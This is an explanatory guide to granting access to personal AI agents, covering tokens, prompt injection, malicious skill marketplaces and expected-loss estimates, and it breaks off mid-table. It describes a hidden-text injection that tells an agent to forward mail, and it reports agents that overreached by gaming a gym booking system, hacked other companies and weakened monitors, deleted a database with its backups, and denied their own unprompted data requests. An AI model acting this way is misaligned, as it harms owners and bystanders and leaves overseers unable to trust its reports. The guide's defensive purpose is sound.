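# Deciding what access to give a personal AI agent

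## What a personal agent is and what granting access means

A personal AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and takes actions using one person's accounts, files or devices. The model is usually a large language model, the same kind of program that powers a chatbot, which takes in text, and often images, and produces text. A chatbot only displays that text to the user, while the software around an agent's model turns some of it into actions, such as sending an email, changing a file or paying a bill. Shivam, in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, distinguishes personal agents, which work across one person's whole digital life, from enterprise agents, which companies build for a single function such as processing invoices.

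The owner of a personal agent has to decide which parts of their life the agent can access, usually at setup, before anyone knows exactly what it will do there.

### The products in use in late 2026

Some owners run the agent themselves. The best-known program for this is Peter Steinberger's OpenClaw, which anyone can download and modify. It runs on the owner's hardware or on a cheap rented server. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has gathered over 330,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub since its release in November 2025, though a star is closer to a bookmark than to an installation. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes a typical hobbyist setup, in which Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru, uses one OpenClaw module to summarise the previous day's important Gmail messages and another to turn on his PC and vacuum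 chosen rooms.

Most newcomers will encounter the second kind, a consumer service that a company runs in its own cloud. Google announced Gemini Spark in May 2026, SpaceXAI put Grok Bot into beta in August, Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI published *Introducing dots* on 29 September. These services require no technical skill, and they keep working after the owner closes the app.

Coding agents are the third kind. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read the code of a software project, edit its files and run commands to test the result. These kinds overlap. For example, a Dot has its own cloud computer but can also connect to the owner's PC and control it, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*.

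The clearest adoption figure is Meta's own count for Muse. On an earnings call in late October 2026, about a month and a half after launch, Mark Zuckerberg said that Muse had more than 10 million users in the US and Canada and that roughly a quarter used it daily, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption*. The daily share is a better indicator of how many people rely on the agent, but not of how many have given it access, because people who stopped using it without disconnecting their accounts may still have active permissions.

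The example throughout is a self-employed web developer who wants to hand part of her daily routine to a personal agent. She has one mailbox, a laptop that holds her clients' code, and a cloud account, which she uses to manage the rented servers that host a client's online shop.

### How the agent works

Suppose a client emails the developer to say that delivery now takes five days instead of three, and asks her to correct the shop's website. She has told her agent to handle small requests like this.

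The agent starts work when something triggers it. The trigger is often a message from the owner, but it can also be a set time or an event, in this case the arrival of the client's email. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) gives the example of a recurring check of monthly credit card statements for new subscription fees. Some agents need even less prompting. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) lists "work that starts without a prompt" among the things its designers had to accommodate. By November the company was publishing as SpaceXSI, and its *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) described bots that notice work that needs doing and offer to do it.

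The surrounding software then assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before producing any output. For the delivery request, the context might contain the developer's standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, a description of each available tool, and the client's email. The standing instructions are usually in a file named something like soul.md, claude.md or agents.md. MK explains that the owner uses this file to set out how the agent should behave and what it must not do without asking. The model works only from this context and what it learned in training.

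The model produces more text from the context. If that text is an ordinary reply, the job is over. If it is a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names an operation and its details, then ordinary software outside the model, not the model itself, acts on the laptop. The first call might be a search of the project folder for the words "delivery time". The software runs the call, refuses it, or pauses and shows the owner an approval prompt, a request to allow that one action. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises such a pause before sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase, and Google designed Spark to ask before those two actions as well.

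The result of the call, say a list of three files, goes back into the context as text, and the model runs again. A second call opens one of the files, a third changes the sentence, and a fourth puts the new version on the server. This repetition distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that uses the same model. Agents "run in a loop", in the words of KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. Wang and colleagues describe variants of this loop, including ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and another in which it writes a complete plan first and then works through it. When the model chooses each step based on the last result, an owner who approves the task at the start cannot know which actions she has approved. The developer agreed to a corrected sentence, but that could involve one file or the shop's whole configuration, depending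 on what the search finds.

An agent keeps some information after a job ends. OpenClaw commonly records recent conversations in a small local database and stores preferences and knowledge in a second one that it can search by meaning. Muse also remembers details its owner mentioned only once, and the owner can tell it to forget them. Memory makes the agent more useful, but a sentence from today's email can also turn up in the context of an unrelated job next month, even after the owner has deleted the email.

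### Grants, tokens and scopes

A grant is a permission the owner gives the agent, such as permission to read a mailbox or run commands. It normally stands until the owner withdraws it. Grants to the same account can differ greatly. Meta lets people choose whether Muse only reads their mail or also sends mail on their behalf. When a Dot looks for useful work in the background, its tools are read-only, so it cannot send messages or change anything in an app.

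An online account usually recognises an agent by a token, a stored credential that lets the agent use the account without the password. When the developer clicks "connect" and confirms, her mail provider issues a token and the agent's software keeps it. The token has a scope, the list of operations it permits. If the scope covers reading but not sending, the mail provider will reject every attempt to send, whatever the model has written. A standing instruction that forbids sending can't guarantee this, because it is only text for the model to read. Shivam points out that an attacker who obtains a token could get into the connected application, so owners need to be able to restrict and revoke tokens.

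Some grants come without a scope. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) advertises bots that sign in to websites "with no clean API", that is, sites without a proper interface for other software. An agent that signs in through a browser, as a person would, can generally do whatever the person could do there. Similarly, commands that an agent runs on the developer's laptop have all of her rights unless something else restricts them, so they can read every file she can, including any tokens that other programs have saved on the disk. An agent's reach is everything it could read or change with its grants, including whatever those grants unlock. The developer may have granted only permission to run commands on her laptop, but the agent's reach may extend to the cloud account and the client's shop.

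Owners also misjudge permissions that look simple. KSL reports that Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, expected Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer for his keyboard or gave out his address, but he had set his Facebook Marketplace permissions to "always allow".

Revoking an agent's access only limits what it can see from then on. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told reporters that an agent with access to a credit card account reads the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has already seen. OpenAI lets users stop Dots and ChatGPT from sharing memory, but this does not automatically delete what the agent received before. An inbox also contains other people's messages, so if the developer connects hers, she gives the agent whatever her clients wrote to her in confidence, without their being asked.

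### Untrusted content and prompt injection

Untrusted content is any text, image or file that someone other than the owner could have created, even if it looks harmless. It includes an invoice from an unknown company, and also an email from a client of ten years, because someone else may have got into the client's account. For the developer, it also includes web pages, customer reviews in the shop, and the comments in a free code library she downloaded.

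Prompt injection means placing instructions in such content. The agent may then follow them as if its owner had given them. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* explains that an attacker need only plant the instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will come across during a legitimate task. The email about delivery times could carry an extra paragraph in white letters on a white background, telling the agent to forward the last twenty messages to an outside address. The developer would see nothing odd, but the model would still read the hidden text. If the agent complies, it has been hijacked and acts for the attacker from then on.

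One reason engineers don't simply make the model ignore instructions from anyone but the owner is that the owner's request, the standing instructions and the email all reach the model as one run of text. Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. For instance, a well-written shop database receives a customer's name through a separate channel from its commands, so a command typed into the name field is stored as a name and never run. Today's language models have no separate channel for data.

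The software inserts markers to show where the owner's message ends and a tool's result begins, but these are part of the same run of text, and attackers can imitate them. Wang and colleagues report earlier research in which crafted markers blurred the boundaries between user instructions, the assistant's own history and tool outputs. Developers also train models to give the owner's words priority. This helps, but it produces only a strong tendency, and an attacker can keep rewording a message until the model no longer follows that tendency. The standing instruction file has the same weakness. MK says it makes it harder for the agent "to argue about who it is supposed to be", and it may well steady the agent's behaviour in ordinary use, but it is still just one passage in the context, and the other passages also influence what the agent does.

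Even with a cleaner format, the agent would still have to decide which emailed requests to carry out, because the developer wants it to act on some of them. "Please change the delivery time to five days" is an instruction from somebody other than the owner, and the agent's job is to carry it out. "Please also send me the login for the server" has the same form. To tell them apart, the model must judge what the developer would want it to do for this sender on this occasion, and it can judge wrongly.

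### What it means to trust an agent

From here on, trust means deciding to accept a possible loss. The developer trusts an agent with her mailbox if she knows it might leak or delete her mail and connects it anyway to save hours of work. She doesn't have to feel confident, and feeling confident doesn't count as trust if she has never considered what she could lose.

An agent's trustworthiness is how often, and how badly, it would go wrong with a given set of grants. The trust a user places in an agent can easily differ from its trustworthiness. For example, a user might sensibly let a clumsy agent sort a folder of photographs that is backed up in two other places, but keep an excellent agent away from the only copy of a client's orders.

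Two people CBS News interviewed made opposite decisions about similar products. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, would love the help but keeps commercial agents away from his email, bank details and health records. Chris Franco, who founded a marketing firm, lets Muse and Grok Bot search his Gmail and collect his receipts in a spreadsheet. He knows this exposes sensitive family matters but thinks the benefit outweighs it. The two probably disagree about how likely an agent is to misbehave, but they also differ over what they would mind losing, which no test of the agent could settle.

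Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School offered the rule of thumb that people should not trust an agent with information they would not trust to another person. This seems right as a minimum, but passing the test is not enough, because agents and human assistants fail in different ways. Matz noted that guilt and shame hold people back from betraying a confidence, and that an agent has neither. An agent might also obey instructions hidden in invisible text, which a human assistant is unlikely to do.

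Deciding whether to trust an agent involves several decisions, because its owner relies on the model, the surrounding software, the provider and the content the agent reads. The model has to understand the task and stay within it. OpenClaw lets its owner switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others, so the developer could replace the model she relies on overnight without changing any of the access she has granted.

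The controls in the surrounding software need to work as described. An approval prompt has to appear when it should, and a read-only tool has to be unable to write. Muse relies heavily on such controls. According to Meta, which makes Muse, a separate agent called the Sentinel has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. OpenClaw users can add to the surrounding software by installing "skills", which are packages of instructions and code written by other people. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by the network company Cisco that 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills had at least one vulnerability.

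Trusting the provider means accepting what the company may do with the data and whose interests the agent may favour. Meta says it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems and lets people opt out of having their interactions used for training. It also plans a version that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it", which suggests that Meta can now. On conflicts of interest, the consumer advocate Lindsay Owens pointed to Walmart's shopping agent, whose users fill baskets almost 40% larger than other shoppers do. That is weak evidence of upselling, since people with long lists may be more likely to use an assistant, but the conflict is real. Running OpenClaw at home means trusting one fewer company, but the company that supplies the model still receives the context unless the model also runs on the owner's machine.

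The owner does not choose the content the agent reads. Even if the developer picks a better model, stricter software and a more scrupulous provider, her mailbox will still accept a message from anyone who knows the address.

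## Four ways an agent's access turns into harm

The developer's agent could do damage because of a hostile email, because somebody had tampered with the software it runs on, or with no attacker involved. Sources of harm fall into four categories, and a defence against one may offer no protection against another.

A mistake is an action that fails to do what the owner asked because the agent got a fact or an instruction wrong. For example, it might write "five weeks" instead of "five days" on the shop's delivery page. Overreach is an action the agent takes to further the owner's task without the owner's authorisation, such as rewriting the shop's returns policy to match the new delivery time. In a hijack, the agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in something it read. A compromised component is a part of the agent's software that works against the owner or lets an attacker in,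 either by design or because of a flaw.

### Mistakes

Shane Mac, who runs the start-up XMTP Labs, had two Grok Bots. "Personal CFO" had read-only access to his bank accounts, and "Chief of Staff" had access to his company's Slack. In October 2026, according to Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, an employee warned him that his bank balances, house project costs and recurring bills had appeared in a team message. Mac concluded that the agent had confused chat groups with similar names and "handled an ambiguous instruction badly".

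Accounts differ on how the data reached Slack. Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack* reports that the finance bot had no access to Slack but could communicate with a bot that did. Because of the title "CFO", the second bot posted in the executives' channel, where colleagues could see the figures for about two hours. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) adds that the agents shared one cloud computer. In every version, a report meant for Mac went to the wrong audience without anyone attacking him, so this was a mistake. Read-only access stopped the finance bot from moving his money, but it did not limit where the balances could go once the bot had read them.

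Agents also make up information. In November 2026 Reuters reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees complained about the company's AI agent, Muse. Some said it had reported transactions that never happened, or made up prices for products they did buy, which cost them money, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Another said Muse had accidentally enrolled a dog in premium insurance at $888 a month instead of $200, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a mensajes y datos sensibles* (2026).

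A better model should reduce mistakes more than it reduces any other source of harm, because developers train models to understand instructions and get facts right. But even a low error rate adds up. Annica Benning, a communications professional, told Mint that her agent works perfectly 90% of the time. At that rate, someone who gives an agent ten errands a day should expect about one to go wrong every day. At 99%, they should expect about one every ten days. An owner who gives a more reliable model more errands, or more important ones, may suffer as much harm as before.

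The best defences either catch an error before it takes effect or make it reversible. For example, an agent can draft a message instead of sending it, and a backup lets the user restore a wrongly deleted folder. Mac would probably have noticed the name of a company channel in an approval prompt. Properly separating the two bots would also have helped, since they had different names but could still exchange data.

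### Overreach

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber-security agency, published advice about the incident the next day. It described the behaviour as specification gaming, which means achieving the stated objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended.

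This was overreach and not a mistake because the agent achieved what its owner had asked for, but by a method the owner had never approved. A stranger bore part of the harm. Owners can't assume that the provider is responsible for harm to other people. The Straits Times notes, for example, that Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does.

An approval system can also have gaps. Benning had returned a swimsuit and asked her agent, made by a start-up called Instinct, to suggest alternatives. It sent her a link to approve its choice, then bought a bikini, although she says she never approved it. She says this happened because Instinct sends an approval link for anything bought with a credit card, and this purchase used store credit.

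Owners sometimes authorise more than they realise. Matt Robb, the seller who had set his Marketplace permissions to "always allow", learned that a buyer had turned up outside his house late at night. Muse had agreed the sale, given out the address and told the arriving buyer "Yep, I'm here!", according to Boston 25 News, which ran the same article as KSL. Arranging a pickup was part of selling the keyboard, and Robb's setting allowed it, so sharing the address was not overreach in the sense used here. The false claim to be at home was a mistake. A narrower setting would have given Robb the chance to stop both.

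Owners and providers can also disagree about what an owner has authorised. In a post Reuters reviewed, a Meta employee said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She did not recall giving it access to other apps. Reuters reproduced this with help from Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. On an Android phone, Muse retrieved Signal messages through its permission to see notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with accessibility tools, a route Apple has since largely closed. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

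Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Meta also told Ars Technica that its employees use different versions from the public, Infobae reports. Even if Roberts is right about the permissions, someone who lets an app see notifications may not have agreed to let it read private messages, though the permission makes that technically possible. If the employee never wanted Muse to look at Signal, its reminder was overreach even though the phone's settings allowed it.

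A product's design can also cause overreach. NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) reports that two Grok Bots on employees' accounts made 31 unprompted requests to Gmail, Slack, GitHub and other services over five days. During a single afternoon, one employee turned down four separate offers of regular check-ins, and the bot replied that it would make no more. The next morning it tried every app its owner had ever connected. NewCore's gateway, which holds an agent's requests until the owner approves them, stopped all 31 before they reached any data.

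NewCore sells that gateway, so it has an interest in the finding, and two accounts are too few to show how common the behaviour is. But according to NewCore, the bot maker's own support team confirmed that a built-in background feature had made the requests and that no setting could turn it off. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that the maker has since added an administrator setting to disable the check-ins, which remain on by default. When an employee asked the bot about its activity, it denied making any requests. An agent's account of its own actions is just more text from the model, so an owner who wants a reliable record needs a log kept by other software.

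A better model would not have prevented those check-ins, since the surrounding software started them. When the model itself chooses the shortcut, a better model could be more or less likely to overreach. A model that is better at inferring what people want should recognise that a gym member doesn't want to push someone off a waiting list, but a weaker model might never have found a way around the booking rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had unexpectedly hacked other companies and weakened systems designed to monitor them, The Straits Times reports. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and California cites the hack in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

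The main defence against overreach is a hard limit, a restriction that ordinary software enforces whatever the model decides. If the developer's agent can edit only the delivery page, it cannot rewrite the returns policy, however helpful that might seem. ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review their actions, particularly those that could affect other people.

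It also helps to tell the agent to stop and report when the permitted steps don't work, and this instruction is easy to write. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an AI testing company, gave agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon an impossible task and often told them to "NEVER stop, NEVER give up". Some tried to hack the website of the research organisation Epoch AI in search of test answers that did not exist. The company designed the test to see whether it could provoke such behaviour, so the result is little evidence of how often ordinary errands end this way.

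### Hijacks

In a hijack, unlike a mistake, someone has chosen the outcome. Most mistakes with a mailbox will do little harm, because a wrong recipient or a misread date is unlikely to be the most damaging one possible. An attacker looks for the most valuable thing the agent can reach. The possible loss therefore depends heavily on which permissions the owner has combined, since an agent that can both read secrets and send messages can carry out the whole theft by itself.

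NewCore notes that recent attacks on companies' AI assistants began with instructions in a document, an email or a calendar invitation. Checks that an agent runs in the background without being asked are therefore more dangerous than they look, because an agent that opens the inbox every hour will read a malicious message even if its owner gives it no work that day.

Better models resist some attacks. In one phishing attempt, attackers used a flaw in the template for SpaceXAI's invitation emails to send malicious links. Grok Bot identified the email as suspicious, according to Cybernews. But an attacker can try again with different wording. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider may block an attacker who keeps trying, but a low failure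 rate still protects less against someone who can repeat the attack than against accidents.

The dependable defence is therefore to limit what a hijacked agent can do. If the developer's agent can't send anything outside her own account, instructions to forward her clients' messages will fail even when the model follows them. She can also limit how much untrusted content the agent reads, for instance by giving it one folder of client requests instead of the whole inbox. An approval prompt helps only if the owner notices that the request is wrong.

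### Compromised components

Skills, the add-on packages of instructions and code, create a different risk because the owner installs them. A hidden instruction in an email affects the agent when it reads that email, while a malicious skill can influence any job for which the agent loads it. The skill's instructions may work exactly like a prompt injection, but the owner can prevent the attack by refusing to install the skill.

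Owners usually approve a skill as a whole. It can then read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Agent Skills in the Wild*, the same paper, describes a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Cato CTRL used an apparently harmless "GIF Creator" skill to download and run ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

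Liu and colleagues carried out the first large audit of skills. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and analysed 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short entries and others that did not fit the study. One program searched the files for risky code and phrases, and a second looked for problems such as hidden text and manipulative instructions. They then used a language model to assess whatever either program had flagged. They classed 26.1% of the skills as vulnerable and estimated that the true share was between 23% and 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute a 26% figure to Cisco, but it almost certainly comes from this audit, since the sample size and the share both match.

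Two security researchers checked 200 skills by hand. About 87% of those the process had flagged did have a problem, and the process had flagged about 83% of the skills with problems. "Vulnerable" includes deliberate theft, careless programming, and patterns that could be dangerous without any bad intent, such as downloading other code without specifying a version. Only 5.2% of the skills had high-severity patterns, which Liu and colleagues consider strongly suggestive of malice.

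In early February 2026, the security company Koi Security disclosed an attack campaign called ClawHavoc on ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Koi's first audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, according to *ASTELD* (2026). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a later analysis traced at least 1,184 to twelve publisher accounts. The malicious skills stole passwords saved in browsers, cryptocurrency wallet data, and the keys that give access to servers and AI services. Publishing a skill required little more than an account over a week old, and the attackers inflated download counts and ratings, so users could not rely on popularity to judge whether a skill was safe.

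Later researchers also tried to count only skills they could confirm as malicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) tested how suspicious skills behaved, and *MalSkills* (2026) reviewed flagged skills by hand.

| Audit | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | Any vulnerability, deliberate or not | 26.1% |
| Koi Security, as reported in *ASTELD* | 2,857 | Malicious skills on ClawHub | 341 (12%) |
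| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Malicious skills confirmed by behaviour | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 400 (0.27%) |

Even the confirmed counts are uncertain. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) rechecked 157 skills, apparently the same ones, and found only 95 clearly malicious. Both large counts also start from what automated tools flagged, so they leave out any malicious skills the tools missed. A reasonable reading is that about a quarter of skills deserved a closer look in late 2025, and that confirmed malicious skills make up well under 1% of large collections, though the share can be far higher during a campaign against a single marketplace.

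Marketplaces now scan skills automatically, but the results are unreliable. In March 2026, ClawHub labelled 46.8% of its skills suspicious, while SkillsDirectory labelled 6%. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared 2,887 flagged skills with the software projects they belonged to and found that only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. The comparison left out ClawHub, the marketplace that ClawHavoc hit, because its skills have no such projects, so the finding does not show that ClawHub's flagged skills are safe.

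Scanners miss bad skills too. *MalSkills* found 262 of its malicious skills in three marketplaces that already had security checks. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings between March and June 2026, and that its three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 listings they had all checked. In a pool of 276 skills, the most sensitive scanner caught about 61% of those that human experts thought needed review, and the least sensitive caught about 22%. The pool is small, and the experts also flagged skills that weren't outright malware, but a clean scan isn't enough reason to install a skill.

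Components can also be dangerous by accident. An attack called ClawJacked, which the developers have since blocked, let an attacker take control of OpenClaw through a connection to the program on the owner's computer. Some complaints about Muse may also belong here. An employee who says he never shared his bank account with Muse received two bank balances during a chat about fishing weather. Roberts said many such messages were hallucinations (made-up content) and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether Muse had invented the balances or disclosed another person's. Inventing them would be a mistake by the model. If they were real, Meta's software would have failed to keep two users' data separate, and no setting on the employee's account could have fixed that.

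A better model gives only partial protection from bad components. It may refuse a skill's instruction to collect passwords, but a script bundled with the skill can collect them without going through the model. A better model also doesn't fix flaws in the software around it. The developer can protect herself by installing few skills, reading each one first, choosing authors she has reason to trust, and keeping the agent's software up to date. Restricting which files and accounts the agent can reach limits the damage if one of those choices turns out badly.

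### A hard case: the clean-up

Suppose the developer asks her agent to correct the delivery time on the shop's website. While searching the project folder, the agent opens a maintenance guide that recommends deleting old uploads to keep the site fast. The agent then deletes a folder that contains the only copies of her client's product photographs.

If a former colleague wrote the guide in good faith, this is overreach, because the user asked for one corrected sentence and the agent also tidied up. If she had asked it to tidy the project, following the guide would have been part of the job, and deleting photographs the shop still needed would have been a mistake. But an attacker could have put the same advice in a free code library, hoping that someone's agent would act on it. That would be a hijack, even though the text contains no obvious command.

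The guide could also have come with a skill she installed, which would make it a compromised component. Even then, she would not know whether anyone meant her harm. Liu and colleagues distinguish between people who publish malicious skills, attackers who take over harmless ones, and careless developers, any of whom could have given her the same page of bad advice.

So the cause depends on what the owner asked for, who wrote the text, why they wrote it and how it reached the agent. The wording may be identical each time, so a filter that checks only the wording cannot tell an attack from honest advice. A better model might identify that deleting uploads has nothing to do with delivery times, which would help if the guide was written in good faith and might help if it was written as an attack.

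Afterwards, the developer should treat the deletion as a hijack until she has a good reason to think otherwise. Revoking tokens and checking what the agent sent would take her an afternoon, but if she wrongly assumes an innocent cause, an attacker may still be using her accounts. Whatever the cause, the photographs would be safe if she had already set up either a backup that the agent cannot reach or a hard limit that prevents the agent, its skills and their scripts from deleting anything in that folder.

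## Estimating the possible loss and deciding whether to accept it

Losing the folder of product photographs could set the developer back ten minutes or drive away a client. The damage depends on how much else the agent could access, how much she can undo, and how soon she notices.

### Reach, reversibility and detection time

The agent's reach, meaning everything it could read or change, sets the upper limit of a loss. If its commands work only inside the shop's project folder, the most it can delete is that folder, but if they can also use a cloud login saved on the laptop, it could delete the whole shop. Reach can also be larger than the owner thinks. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenClaw decides when to use its skills and how to chain them, so a small permission mistake can become much more serious.

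OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, includes a measure that works just as well for an individual. An agent's "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. If the developer's agent can only draft refunds for the shop's customers, its maximum completed effect is a bad draft. If it can issue refunds of up to $50 without asking, it could issue two hundred overnight and pay out as much as $10,000, so she would also need a limit on the daily total.

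Reversibility is how much of a loss the owner can recover, and how much time and money that takes. The loss that matters is whatever can't be recovered, plus the time and money spent on recovery. With a good backup, the owner of the deleted photographs loses only the time it takes to restore them. But a backup does little to make a loss reversible if the agent can delete it too. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) mentions an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company in April and ended up deleting the company's database and all its backups.

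Disclosure is usually the hardest loss to reverse. OpenAI points out that an agent that has read sensitive records can still disclose them by another permitted route, even if it needs approval to send a message.

Detection time is how long a harm goes on before the owner notices it. It matters because some harms grow the longer they continue, and some can be undone only for a limited time. Suppose the developer's mail provider keeps deleted messages for 30 days. If she notices a wrong deletion within that time, she can restore the messages with a few clicks, but after that they are gone. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a user who asked OpenClaw to organise and archive old emails. It classed many of them as expired and deleted them in one batch, and the user noticed too late to step in.

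People outside may wait much longer to be notified. According to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending broke into an Australian government statistics site on 18 June 2026, and the government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it.

Matt Fredrikson, who founded the AI security company Gray Swan AI, told CBS News that owners can ask their agent for a plain-language summary of how it completed a task. Asking takes little effort and may reveal an honest mistake, but a hijacked agent may well give a reassuring summary, so the summary can't replace a log kept by other software.

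### Avoid, reduce, transfer or accept

Risk managers usually distinguish four responses to a risk. An owner can avoid it by not doing what creates it, reduce its probability or size, transfer the cost to someone else, or accept it.

A user can avoid a risk without giving up the agent. Lynette Owens, a consumer education expert at TrendLife, is happy for an agent to research products and compare deals but would not let it use her credit card. That way she gets most of the help without the risk of an unwanted purchase.

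Someone who wants the agent to buy things can reduce the risk by giving it a prepaid card. A card with $25 on it is safer than an instruction to spend no more than $25, because a prompt injection can't make the agent spend more than the card holds.

Transferring the loss to a card issuer is less dependable than many people assume, because the issuer may not refund a bad purchase. Douglas J. Wood, a media and technology attorney, told CBS News that someone who gives an agent their card details has made it an authorised user, and that US federal law would not protect them if it overspends. This is one lawyer's reading, but an owner would be unwise to count on a refund. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, raise the same doubt about a planned service from Visa and OpenAI. They ask why anyone would trust it if Visa won't take responsibility for purchases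 the customer didn't want.

The agent's provider may not pay either. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A self-employed developer may well have signed up as a business customer.

Insurance is the remaining option. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that reveals its owner's client engagements to another agent while the two work on a shared task, and classifies it under professional liability and cyber insurance. Before she connects the mailbox, the developer should ask her insurer whether her own policy would pay in such a case, though even full payment wouldn't make her clients' letters confidential again.

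The owner accepts whatever risk remains after the other responses, whether or not she has thought about it. Chris Franco, the marketing founder who lets agents search his Gmail, reduces his exposure by giving the agents strict instructions and monitoring what they do, and he knowingly accepts the rest.

### Expected loss and repeated attempts

To compare options, the developer can estimate the expected loss of each one, which is the average loss if she could live through the same year many times:

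expected loss = the sum, over all harms, of (probability of the harm × loss after recovery)

A 2% chance of losing $5,000 adds $100 to the expected loss, and so does a 50% chance of losing $200. The total is correct even if some harms tend to happen together, as long as she counts each dollar of damage once.

The probability of a hijack depends partly on how often attackers try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

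chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent resists 99.5% of attacks (p = 0.5%) and meets 200 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. This matches the earlier result for 100 attempts at 1%, because when p is small the chance depends almost entirely on n × p, which is 1 in both cases. Halving an agent's failure rate therefore leaves this chance almost unchanged if its owner also exposes it to twice as many attacks.

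The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers adapt, so the fiftieth message may be much better than the first. Attackers also share methods. If thousands of people use the same model, attackers may have practiced on somebody else's agent, so the first malicious email the developer receives may already use wording that works. In both cases p rises as the attempts go on, and 63% is too low.

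It can also be too high. If an attacker sends 200 copies of one message, and a wording that fails once always fails, the 200 copies amount to a single attempt with a 0.5% chance of success. When each of 200 attempts has a 0.5% chance, the overall chance can be anywhere from 0.5% to 100%, depending on how the attempts are related.

A single successful attack can also have lasting effects, so the attacker doesn't need to try again. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers planted lasting instructions in an agent's workspace over several steps. The attack succeeded 95.5% of the time against models that had resisted single-message injections well.

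### A worked example: the developer's mailbox

All figures in this example are assumptions chosen to show the method. The developer compares three options over one year and values her time at $50 an hour.

With full access, the agent reads, sends and deletes mail without asking, which saves her 150 hours. If an attacker hijacks it, they use password-reset emails to get into her cloud account and wreck the client's shop, a loss of $200,000 after recovery.

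With read-only access, the agent shows her summaries and suggested replies, which she sends herself. It has no other tool that could send text out of the mailbox. This arrangement saves her 100 hours. If somebody hijacks the agent, the worst result is that it puts false bank details in a summary and she pays a $5,000 invoice to a thief.

If she gives the agent no access, it saves her nothing and adds no loss. Her mailbox has its ordinary risks under every option, so they don't affect the comparison.

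| Assumed value for one year | Full access | Read-only | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | $7,500 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Ordinary errors | 50% × $1,000 = $500 | 50% × $200 = $100 | $0 |
| Leak by the provider | 1% × $20,000 = $200 | 1% × $20,000 = $200 | $0 |
| Hijack | 1% × $200,000 = $2,000 | 1% × $5,000 = $50 | $0 |
| Expected loss | $2,700 | $350 | $0 |
| Time saved minus expected loss | $4,800 | $4,650 | $0 |

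On these figures, full access is better by $150. But the 1% chance of a hijack was a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The next table varies that chance a hundredfold and keeps everything else the same.

| Assumed chance of a hijack in the year | Full access | Read-only | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +$6,600 | +$4,695 | $0 |
| 1% | +$4,800 | +$4,650 | $0 |
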